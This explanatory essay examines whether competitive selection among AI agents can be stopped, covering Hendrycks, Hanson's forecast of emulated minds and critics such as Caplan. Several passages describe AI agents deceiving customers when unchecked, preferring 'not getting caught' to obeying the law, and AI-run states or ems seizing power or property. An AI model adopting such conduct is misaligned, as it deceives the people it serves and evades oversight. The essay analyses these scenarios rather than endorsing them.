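# Fatalist and adaptive responses to competitive selection among AI agents

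## The claim that selection among AI agents cannot be stopped

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies already run agents in large numbers, and many forecasters expect them to take over most paid work and a growing share of the related decisions. Some writers go further and claim that competition among these agents will decide which values and ways of life survive, and that no government or treaty can prevent it.

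Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies, or last longer, come to make up more of a population. Fatalism about selection is the view that this process will determine the long-run outcome whatever anyone does now. If the fatalists are right, much of the work on making AI safe is wasted, or at best delays that outcome.

### Conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three requirements for selection: individuals must differ from one another, different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they do. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he also offers two new formulations.

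The three principles do not refer to genes. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would satisfy them as well as biological inheritance, and he described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved. With a chemical present that slowed copying, one mutant molecule doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so the mutant could quickly take over.

Selection can also occur without scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The slower strain's share shrinks, but its numbers keep rising. Its shrinking share leads to extinction only if food or space is limited, and this distinction matters when the slower strain stands for humanity.

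In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the scheme to AI, calling its conditions variation, retention and differential fitness. Agents could differ in their goals, picture of the world and skill at planning. Developers retain much of an old agent when they customize it, and even a model trained from scratch inherits data and methods that worked before. Firms with weaker designs copy stronger designs.

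To illustrate the conditions for selection, suppose a firm runs 100 sales agents. Ninety describe the product accurately and earn 10 a week each. The other ten exaggerate whenever a customer cannot check, and earn 12 each. Each weekend the firm fills the next week's 100 places with copies of the two kinds, in proportion to each kind's total earnings. The exaggerators' share rises from 10% to 11.8% after the first week, because they earned 120 of the 1,020 total. The ratio of exaggerators to honest agents grows by a factor of 1.2 every week. Exaggerators hold almost half the places after twelve weeks and about 91% after twenty-five, even if nobody at the firm likes exaggeration or notices it.

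The Price equation is the general rule behind such calculations, and Hendrycks cites it because it makes no reference to biology. In the equation, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each individual leaves, divided by the average number of copies, plus a term for imperfect copying. For the sales agents, using earnings in place of copies, the covariance is 0.18 and the average is 10.2, which gives the first week's rise of 1.8 percentage points.

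Hendrycks gives the example of the limits that firms place on their agents. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally do better. He adds that the pace of selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years, and that many generations of software could pass in minutes.

### The argument in four steps

The fatalist argues in four steps from a drift toward exaggeration inside one firm to the much broader conclusion that nobody can steer the future.

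1. AI agents will differ, and people or other agents will copy some of them more than others. The evidence on whether AI agents undergo natural selection tests this.
2. In the long run, selection will outweigh deliberate steering. Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied human minds works the idea out in detail. The history of social Darwinism and Joe Carlsmith's work on whether good values can compete put it under strain.
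3. No actor, and no agreement among actors, can end the process. The company Mechanize has published the plainest recent defence of a claim like this one. Guive Assadi's conditions for a chosen future and the record of treaties and bans are the places to check it.
4. Effort therefore belongs elsewhere. That depends on whether starting conditions last or fade, and on how present safety work ranks under each response.

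A person can accept some of the steps and reject others. Some doubt even the first step. *The Selfish Machine* argues that the danger of a superhuman computer depends on whether natural selection produced it. Hendrycks accepts that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and he expects it to favour agents that deceive and seek power. But he writes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and stop the selection. He is an alarmed interventionist, someone who thinks people can and should limit or steer selection among AI agents.

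In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Hanson treats even strong social control as one more environment in which selection operates. Where mobs punish deviation, the descendants will be those who please the mob, and they will do so as a means of leaving more descendants. On this view, a rule-maker changes which behaviours selection favours, but everyone remains subject to selection.

In the Mechanize essay *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) defend something close to the third step. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". Their claim is about which technologies arrive, above all the full automation of work. Extending it to the values of the agents that do the automating would require a further argument.

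### A change that nobody chose

The best-known precedent for the fatalist's picture is the rise of agriculture. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, uses it to introduce what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. In his account, farming produced more food from a piece of land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger. When growth brought them into conflict with foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died, or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

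Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

How much of this was due to competition is open to dispute, and Assadi claims only that his reading is plausible. The economist John Gowdy (2020), in *Our hunter-gatherer future*, argues that an unusually warm and stable climate, beginning about 12,000 years ago, let people in several regions depend more on wild grains, and that this dependence led to farming over several thousand years. In neither account did anyone choose farming, and the two are compatible because Gowdy explains how it began and Assadi explains how it spread.

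The Stone Age case shows that a very large change in how people live can happen without anyone deciding on it, and can leave many of them worse off. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have stopped the change. It is weaker still as evidence that nobody can stop selection among AI agents, because Stone Age people had no means of agreeing on anything across a continent. Assadi makes this point himself, and leaves open whether humanity will choose its future.

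### Whatever people do, or through what they do

In *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999), the philosopher Susan Sauvé Meyer distinguishes fatalism from determinism. Determinism is the view that earlier causes completely determine everything that happens, including human choices. Fatalism is the view that things will happen independently of human choices and efforts. Meyer calls it a common fallacy to infer fatalism from determinism.

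Some philosophers use the words differently. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records two senses. In one, the fatalist accepts determinism and gives up on freedom. In the other, which Craig finds barely coherent, action has no influence on events. According to the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), the difference is that fatalism makes no reference to causes. Meyer's distinction is the useful one here because the dispute over selection is about whether effort makes a difference.

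Ancient philosophers called this fallacy the idle argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as follows. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you see a doctor. One or the other must be true, so seeing a doctor is futile.

In *De Fato* (44 BC), Cicero reports how the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate himself, answered the argument that fate makes action pointless. Chrysippus held that some outcomes are fated whatever else happens, while others are fated only together with something else. Laius cannot father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. A sick person's recovery may likewise be fated together with calling a doctor. The call is then one of the causes of the recovery,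 so it makes no sense to skip it on the grounds that fate has settled the matter.

The same reply works against an idle argument about selection. Suppose a regulator samples the sales agents' conversations and fines exaggeration, which costs each exaggerating agent an average of 3 a week. Exaggerators now bring in 9, while honest agents bring in 10. After twelve weeks, exaggerators hold about 3 of the 100 places, compared with almost half if there had been no fines. Selection continues, but it now favors honest agents because the regulator acted. A determinist can believe that all of this was bound to happen, including the regulator's actions, and still think the regulator's work worth doing.

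Fatalists answer that there will always be another firm beyond the regulator's reach. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two imaginary states run by AI systems. One devotes itself to the pleasures of its human population. The other spends less on its humans and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and might in time take over the first. This is a proper argument that doesn't depend on fate. If it is right, the outcome is simple in Chrysippus's sense, because every route leads to it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its path. Whether every route does lead to the same outcome is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between technologies and values.

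Another Stoic image is closer to the attitude of those who would adapt. A dog tied to a moving cart can trot along willingly or be dragged. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* cautions against taking this to mean that outcomes arrive no matter what anyone decides, since that would undermine Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument.

### Impossible to stop, or too costly

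"Cannot be stopped" can mean either that no available action would end the competition, or that ending it would require something worse than the competition itself, such as a world government strong enough to police every copy of every agent. Writers on this subject do not always distinguish the two.

Barnett and colleagues think that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but probably cannot forgo it altogether. Hanson instead argues, in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, that a world government set up to control competition in the name of shared values would be bad, because those values are themselves drifting and are not so precious. Assadi allows that stopping competition from eroding human values may be intractable, or that the attempt may carry serious risks.

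The claim that selection cannot be stopped and the claim that stopping it would be too dangerous depend on different evidence. One durable ban on a technology with large and immediate advantages would refute the strong form of the first claim. It would not refute the second, which depends on how dangerous the enforcer would be and how bad the future would be without steering. *The Choice Transition* describes the barriers to choosing humanity's long-run path as barriers of degree and no longer of kind, which would make the danger of intervening the main open question. Strictly, a person who thinks intervention is possible but too dangerous is not a fatalist, though they may give the same practical advice as one.

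### The responses

The first response is to adapt, either by accepting that selection will continue and trying to do well within it, or by attaching what one values to whatever wins. Hanson, its main advocate, holds that anything unusual about present civilization, such as open inquiry, can last only if people make it part of something that will survive.

Others would focus on near-term welfare. If people can't influence the far future, they can still improve the well-being of those alive before it arrives. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument for faster automation, pointing to medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. But concern for near-term welfare could equally justify a slower pace if the transition itself does most of the harm.

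People who doubt that they can control the competition for long, but think its early stages have lasting effects, can try to shape the starting conditions. The Scientific American article gives the example of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when large animals first appeared in great diversity. The lines that happened to survive founded today's major groups, and on one view things could have gone many other ways. If AI is similar, people have the most leverage now. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) emphasizes institutions, arguing that they steer societies toward disaster or away from it. This response conflicts with strict fatalism, which holds that the outcome will be the same whatever people do.

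A few writers welcome replacement, a position called successionism, which holds that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. This position requires a judgment about value that is not included in the four steps, since something inevitable can still be terrible.

The last response is to intervene. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that if evolution left to itself leads somewhere bad, the only way to avoid long-term disaster is to take control of it, which requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He thought nobody has strong reason to assume the default course is good, though he did not claim to know that it is bad. Hendrycks would start more modestly, with the goals developers give their agents, constraints on what agents can do, and institutions that reward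 cooperation. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, rejects total technological determinism in *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay. He maintains that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

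## Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University and once worked as an AI researcher, gives the most detailed account of selection moving faster than deliberate choice. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he supposes that the first machines able to do most human jobs will be emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. He first made the central argument in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), where he predicted that cheap copying of minds would once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history.

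### Copying a mind without understanding it

An emulator is a program that lets a new computer run software written for an old one, even if nobody remembers how that software works. Hanson proposes to move the brain onto a computer in the same way.

In a talk that shares the book's title, Hanson lists three technologies that emulation would require: cheap, fast, parallel computers; scans detailed enough to show each brain cell's type and which other cells it connects to; and models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Engineers could then connect the cell models as the scan shows, building something that responds as the original person would. He guesses that all three technologies might be good enough within about a century.

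Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming if fast computers are the last of the required technologies to arrive, and a narrow one that takes people by surprise if the cell models arrive last.

He also assumes that an em is close to a black box. Its operators can copy it, erase it or change its speed, but they can alter its mind only in small ways. Much of his forecast depends on this assumption, because it keeps ems psychologically human and so lets him apply what social scientists know about people.

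### From copying to subsistence wages

Hanson explains in his 1994 article that wages could rise for the past few centuries because economies grew faster than their populations. A trained em can be copied, and the copy needs neither a childhood nor training, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers to run them.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate his argument. Suppose firms employ 1,000 human lawyers at $100 an hour and would employ twice as many each time the wage halved. Running an em costs $2 an hour in hardware, energy and cooling, and a few ems with legal training decide that a copy of themselves would find life worth living on $4 an hour. At the going wage, each copy earns $96 an hour more than it needs, so investors will readily lend it the money to start. A thousand copies bring the wage down to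 $50. Once there are 5,000 lawyers, the wage is $20, and the humans begin to leave because they cannot live on less. Copying stops when the wage reaches $4 an hour, with 25,000 lawyers employed.

The result would be the same even if most ems refused to copy themselves. A few em lawyers willing to do so would be enough, as long as they could not agree to limit their numbers.

The result is a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker, or a running copy, in existence. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, or no more than about $8 in the example, by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful mind tweaks. Talented workers would also stop earning much more than others, according to a passage of the book that Econlib reprints. A brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as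 a janitor, so em firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than firms do now.

### Which people, and which habits

Once the wage reaches $4, lawyers who can live on less or do more have the advantage. Those content with $3 could fill the market with about 33,000 copies and displace those who insist on $4. But Hanson notes that the wage per unit of output is what matters, so a lawyer who wants $4 an hour and finishes two contracts in that time will beat one who wants $3 and finishes one. Lenders speed up the process by looking for capable people whose values suit them to this life, since such people are the most likely to repay.

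All the copies of one original human make up a clan. Hanson expects clan members to trust each other more than families or identical twins do today, which makes the clan a natural unit for finance, law and politics. His estimates of how many humans would be copied to fill the workforce vary. In 1994 he thought that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if scanning was expensive or hardware very cheap. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose originals would be about one in eight million people. In the talk, he says that most ems would probably be copies of a few hundred people.

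Selection would then favor some attitudes over others. Ems would do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire when the workday is over, which would cut costs by a factor of two or three. An em who thinks of a spur's end as death would refuse such work, while one who thinks of it as forgetting a party after drinking too much would accept. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail because it helps ems get along in their world, whether or not it is philosophically correct.

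Selection acts similarly on the desire to make copies of oneself. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves become a shrinking share of the population. Those who copy themselves for company multiply for a while, then lose ground because too many of their copies don't earn enough to support themselves. In the long run, the winners are lineages that get the best return on everything they spend, including on leisure. Hanson says that "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity disappear. He thinks the desire for children may be the hardest human value to change, though children would be a poor investment.

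### Growth, and what happens to humans

Hanson estimates that today's factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain. The whole economy can't grow that fast because it lacks workers, a shortage that ems would remove. Hanson also estimates the doubling time from history. In his talk, he says the economy doubled every quarter of a million years in the forager era, every thousand years in the farming era and every fifteen years in the industrial era. He calculates in his book that if the next era speeds up by a similar factor, the economy will double every week to month. The round numbers in the talk give a slower range of about three to twelve weeks. Hanson settles on one month, and expects the whole era to last only a year or two. A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a month as more than eighty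 years.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, thinks this growth forecast is absurd. Caplan (2016) points to zoning, regulation and scarce resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that similar obstacles once held back farming and industry, and that any city or nation that overcame them might quickly dominate the world. The two earlier jumps in growth, from farming and industry, are weak evidence for a third of a particular size. Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on such a jump, though, but only on copies multiplying faster than the work for them.

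Humans in this forecast can no longer compete for wages, but they start out owning all the capital, so as a group they grow rich. Those who own nothing starve unless someone supports them. Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that ems will leave human owners alone, as workers today leave pensioners alone, because ems and humans would depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan replies that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance of seizure within that year is around 40%. Hanson doesn't dispute the calculation, but says he never meant to offer more than a hope and can say little about what follows the em era.

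### Forecasting without intervention

Hanson first predicts "what is likely to happen if no special effort is made to avoid it" (quoted from his book by Econlib), then turns to policy. He argues that people can't usefully discuss how to change the future until they know where it is heading without intervention. He therefore assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% in any case.

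This method largely builds in the conclusion that competition wins. A model that assumes nobody is in charge cannot show that nobody could take charge, but it can show that, under that assumption, the outcome requires neither malice nor majority support.

Whether governments could restrain copying is therefore a separate question. Suppose a government limits the lawyers to 5,000 copies. The wage then stays at $20, and Hanson accepts that under strict population control the remaining ems could all be rich. But each illegal copy would earn $16 an hour more than it needs, and a tighter limit would increase the reward for evading it. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until some country went ahead, and that hidden copying might continue even under a world government. In the talk he says that enforcement would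 mean looking at everybody's computer everywhere, which is "possible, but dangerous". He also preferred taxing copies to banning them, though a tax would still require the government to find them.

Hanson starts from competition because, as he told the podcaster David Wright in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, it has been a robust feature of life for billions of years and is among the most reliable guides to strange worlds. For nearly all of that time, however, the competitors had no way to make an agreement. Hanson counts law and government among the things that humans added later.

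### Whether these lives are worth living

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist, because their poverty would involve no hunger, sickness or grime, their virtual homes could be luxurious at almost no cost, and employers would mostly have copied people who love their work. In a review of the book, *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor doubts that "poor" is the right word, since one could as plausibly call ems rich people with high living expenses.

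Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who admired the book, agrees that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world of people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He still objects, because *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty to eat, and because he thinks people may defend their own values even while admitting that those values are provincial and arbitrary.

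Alexander worries more about the small changes Hanson assumes engineers can make to ems. Stimulants already sharpen attention, and an em has no body to suffer the side effects. An employer might give every worker a permanent dose, or control the worker's sense of reward. He expects ems to end up unable to think about anything except the task in front of them. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated firms trade only with each other and no person benefits.

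In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that breaks raise output, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships, so selection would preserve these habits. For example, an em lawyer that works ten hours without stopping might cost $40 and finish eight contracts, or $5 each. If an hour's rest lets it finish nine, the cost falls to $4.44 per contract and selection favors resting. But if some tweak lets it finish ten without rest, the cost falls to $4 and selection would eliminate breaks.

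So the two disagree partly about engineering. A value that survives only because it is useful could lose out to a cheaper substitute, so Hanson's reply is persuasive only until someone finds one for the habits in question. He limits his reply to the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances.

### The objection that employers would copy the docile

Like Hanson, Caplan assumes that minds can be copied, but he expects a different population. He asks why employers who can choose anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

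In a follow-up the next month, Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would initially choose which brains to copy, and self-interest would lead them to pick docile ones. Owners could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to see how much the copies could achieve, then demand as much from all the others under threat of torture. Kindness would only become more expensive as the em economy grew. Because Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, he considers this a great outcome, with humans safe and fabulously rich.

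Hanson's replies are mostly about productivity. He says that threats of pain work for routine physical labour but badly for work that needs creativity or initiative. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and fear of pain does not drive them. He adds that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. He also argues that an owner would gain little when wages are at subsistence level, because running a slave would cost about as much as hiring a free worker.

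The point about wages is weaker than it looks. If hardware costs $2 an hour and a free em earns $4, an owner who pays only for hardware saves just $2 an hour, compared with $98 when lawyers earned $100. But that $2 is half the free worker's wage, and in a fiercely competitive market a firm with half the labour costs will win unless its slaves do much worse work, so Hanson's case depends on the claim that they would.

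Robin Hanson reviewed the history in *The Future of Slavery* and found no support for Caplan's prediction. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, responded that some of the review's statements were wrong and others were open to challenge. Peter McCluskey gave a better reply to Caplan in a comment on Caplan's post. An em running a thousand times faster than its owner would experience daily inspections as two or three years apart. McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubted that slavery had ever worked well under those conditions.

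Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if employers copy docile people. After Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan lowered the figure to 80% in *Hanson's Predictions*. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% from the same notes and attributed half of that to the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Both men assume that selection among copies will be severe, but they disagree about which kind of person it would favour, and the wage mechanism alone doesn't settle that.

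### The forecast without emulations

The book assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. Hanson had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their field had come towards human abilities in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, which at a steady pace implies a total of two to four centuries. Alexander objected in 2016 that AI researchers in large surveys had estimated less than fifty years, and that engineers had built cars and aeroplanes without copying muscles or birds. He was right about the order, since AI agents came first and nobody has emulated a human brain.

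Hanson (2026) presented the scenario again, under the old title *The Age of EM*, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. Others still find it useful for thinking about ordinary AI. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, for example, Beren (2026) names the book as one of the few attempts to describe a world with trillions of AIs.

Much of the economics also applies to other kinds of AI. In his earlier talk, Hanson says that some of his claims hold for any robot whose mind is a computer file, because anyone with the hardware can copy the file. Once robots can do everything a worker does, wages fall to the cost of making robots, which he puts well below what a human needs to live on. Rapid growth requires only that factories can produce a substitute for workers.

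Hanson's practical answer, in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, also applies to any kind of AI. He proposes splitting a share in a diversified fund into two parts. One part becomes the full share if employment collapses by a certain date, for example if the proportion of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. Otherwise, the other part becomes the full share. If a share costs $100 and investors think a collapse unlikely, a worker might buy the first part for $5.

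Human details such as clans, marriages and religious revivals do not carry over to trained AI systems, because they follow from the premise that ems are people. Trained systems also lack two constraints that kept the em economy recognizably human. First, an em would agree to be copied only if it found its life worth living, which held the lawyers' wage at $4 when the hardware cost $2. A company can copy an AI agent without such agreement, so the price of the agent's work can fall to the hardware cost. Second, engineers could make only small changes to an em's mind, whereas developers can retrain an AI model extensively. Hanson's defence against Alexander was that it makes more sense to repair and reuse the habits people already have, and this is much weaker for a system that can be retrained to suit the job.

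## Hanson's argument for adapting to selection

Hanson's forecast of ems assumes that nobody steers the outcome. In his more general writing on selection, he argues that people should adapt to it. He developed this argument over almost thirty years, during which he came to fear too little selection more than too much.

### The dream time

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that selection temporarily shapes human behaviour less than it used to. People in rich countries can act on wild beliefs, or have far fewer children than they could afford, and still live long and happily because wealth limits the harm from their mistakes. Their foraging ancestors also had illusions, but these suited their conditions and rarely did much harm. The title comes from the dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian belief, whose events set the values and laws of society.

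He thinks this era must end because the economy cannot outgrow the population forever. If total income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and Hanson puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at 10^70. So economic growth has to slow almost to nothing. Population growth can then catch up, since groups such as the Hutterites already grow much faster than their neighbours. Most people then end up near subsistence, though Hanson expects them to be basically happy.

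This forecast holds "unless strong central controls prevent it". Hanson also writes that a few choices about coordination, on matters such as nuclear weapons or robots, might permanently change our descendants' options, which a strict fatalist could not accept. Yet he ends by imagining the tragedies that descendants will write about people of our time who foresaw the long adaptive ages ahead, were horrified, and failed to prevent them.

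### What descendants will want

In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants would want what people want now. He drew on a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that selection favours investors who are patient, have accurate beliefs and show a particular degree of caution, valuing each doubling of wealth equally.

Suppose investors can repeatedly bet at even odds on something that happens 60% of the time. Staking everything gives the highest expected return on each round, but the first loss leaves them with nothing. Cautious investors would stake a fifth of their wealth each time, which gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% a round. After enough rounds, they hold nearly all the money.

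In *On Evolved Values* (December 2021), Hanson extends the idea from money to reproduction. Selection favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Humans do this through a mix of habits and desires they barely understand, which can stop working when conditions change. The desire for sex reliably led to children until contraception separated the two. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to do in each new setting. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

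Hanson applies the prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, and he counts AIs among them. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he argues that common fears about AIs' values would apply to any descendants who change.

Hanson extends his point about norm-enforcing mobs to governments. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it. Under an autocrat, selection would favour those who won the autocrat's approval. Hanson says people can still choose to live by their present values, but they must accept that people like them will make up a shrinking share of the future.

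Hanson later changed his mind in part, and in *More On Evolved Values* he expects evolved values to look less alien than he had thought. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. A descendant might know in some part of its mind that it wants long-run influence, but have reason to profess something else to others. People also declare values partly to show who their allies are, and alliances need different values to tell each other apart.

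This concession is smaller than it appears, because it mainly concerns the values that descendants profess, and their decisions could still serve reproduction. But Hanson adds that the more closely others can monitor someone's decisions, the less those decisions can depart from the professed values without inviting charges of hypocrisy.

### The one way out

Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this future is to stop or nearly stop evolution. That would require a strong government over all of civilization, since any group outside its control could keep evolving and outgrow the rest.

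Hanson has two objections to a halt. First, it would last only until humanity met "grabby" aliens, his name for civilizations that expand and take over the space around them. But unless such aliens are near, a halt could last a very long time. Second, a civilization that stands still in a changing universe risks rot. It would cling to its old values while its influence declined, at least compared with what it could have had.

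In 2021, Hanson concluded that this exit didn't seem to him "worth the cost", but he didn't call it impossible. He sounded more doubtful in a later interview with the podcast host Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, where he said that simply stopping change and keeping everything as it is seemed to him neither feasible nor particularly desirable.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson bases his case for rot on analogies to nuclear power, where strong regulation greatly raised costs, and to the long record of empires that rose and fell. Regulators holding back one industry is only loosely similar to the decay of a whole society. Empires are a closer comparison, but they had rivals who could defeat or replace them, and a world government would have none. Hanson himself has raised a different worry about this lack of rivals, that such a government could survive even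 while doing harm.

Rot might also defeat the purpose of the government. One that decayed badly enough could no longer hold evolution still, and selection would resume.

A competent world government would not reassure Hanson either. He had long feared that a world government might rot, destroy civilization or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is good at achieving bad goals.

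These choices leave out a government that lets most things vary and blocks only a few outcomes. *The Choice Transition* describes a similar approach called "deliberate steering", which means effort farsighted enough to anticipate and shape later forces. With enough influence, such steering might last forever without controlling everything. If that is possible, Hanson's argument against stasis is not enough to decide whether people should steer.

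### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent worry began with falling birth rates. He noticed that in standard growth models innovation stops when population declines, so he asked why people were having fewer children. The immediate causes were half a dozen cultural trends, and he came to think that something had gone wrong with the process that shapes culture.

He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's norms that selection no longer corrects. He distinguishes habits that can vary within a culture from norms that everyone in it must share. A person can try a new phone without anyone's permission, and good phones spread. But whole societies enforce rules about marriage, schooling or selling organs, so selection can improve these rules only if there are many societies and the ones with bad rules shrink or copy the others.

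In the interview, Hanson compares this process to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and respond quickly enough. He thinks the four conditions that matter for culture have all worsened since 1700.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | One to two hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture spreading across them |
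| Selection pressure | Famine, war and disease could wipe out a culture with bad norms | Wealth and peace protect it, and differences in birth rate act slowly |
| Pace of outside change | World economy doubled about every thousand years | It doubles in under twenty years |
| Changes in culture itself | Each generation tried to do as the last had done | Activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

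To see why variety matters, suppose every culture has a one in ten chance each century of adopting a custom that slowly ruins it. With 100,000 village cultures, about 10,000 adopt such a custom in a century, and their neighbours absorb them. A single world culture has a 65% chance of adopting one within a thousand years, and it has no neighbour to replace it.

Hanson expects something like the fall of Rome. In *Our Big Oops*, he projects that world population and the economy will soon peak and decline, and that innovation will then stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double every twenty years, would come to dominate. At that rate, the Amish would grow from about 400,000 now to some 410 million in two centuries and pass six billion in 280 years. They would then grow rich, form their own world culture and start to drift as well.

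Hanson minds this because such groups do not value open intellectual inquiry, the thing he values most in present civilization. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as feeling "betrayed and adrift" now that he sees his own culture as broken.

In *dreamtime drift*, Hanson says he came close to this view in 2009 but let the subject of delusions distract him. He had seen that variety and selection pressure were falling, but he had missed the faster change within culture and had not thought about how painful a return to strong selection might be. His 2009 essay describes adaptive behaviour returning by itself, whereas he now thinks it may return only through the collapse of much that he cares about.

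The evidence for drift is uneven. Birth rates have fallen, and there are surely fewer separate cultures. But the claim that selection between cultures matters more than improvement within them rests largely on comparisons with species and industries. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outside reconstruction of a talk he gave in 2024, begins with his claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. When Ivan asks how much more, Hanson says the difference is substantial but he would have to go back to the papers. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. Neither comparison establishes how long a rich world culture can go wrong before it suffers the consequences.

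Cultural drift also complicates the fatalist's case. If Hanson is right, selection on some of the most important human norms has been weak for a century or more, even though no world government was trying to stop it. He can reply that a few centuries is a short time and that the Amish population is still doubling. So his argument supports the claim that selection determines the outcome in the long run, but it also implies that this claim is a poor basis for predicting the next hundred years.

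### Letting capitalism select

In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson lists three fixes that he calls only weakly promising.

The first is for a large polity to adopt a very competent form of government and give it a goal that citizens regard as sacred. Hanson's candidate is futarchy, a system he proposed in which people choose a measurable goal and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it. The goal might be to have a million people living in space as soon as possible. He thinks few voters would make sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, but they might make them to reach space, which a declining civilization would not do.

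The second is for smaller groups to value their own adaptive success directly. Markets would estimate how well a group will be doing in a few centuries, and its leaders would gain or lose as the estimate rose or fell. Hanson admits that this conflicts with the modern taboo on social Darwinism.

The third is more capitalism, by which he means for-profit organizations using tools such as share prices, hostile takeovers and performance pay. He doesn't count marriage and friendship as capitalist, though they are voluntary, because no firm manages them. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* argues that the harshest kinds of competition have usually driven the most evolution: hidden politics among foragers, war among farmers, and capitalism in the industrial era. He would extend capitalism to areas that culture now protects from it. For example, parents could receive a share of the taxes their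 children will pay as adults and sell that share to investors, and for-profit companies could govern towns.

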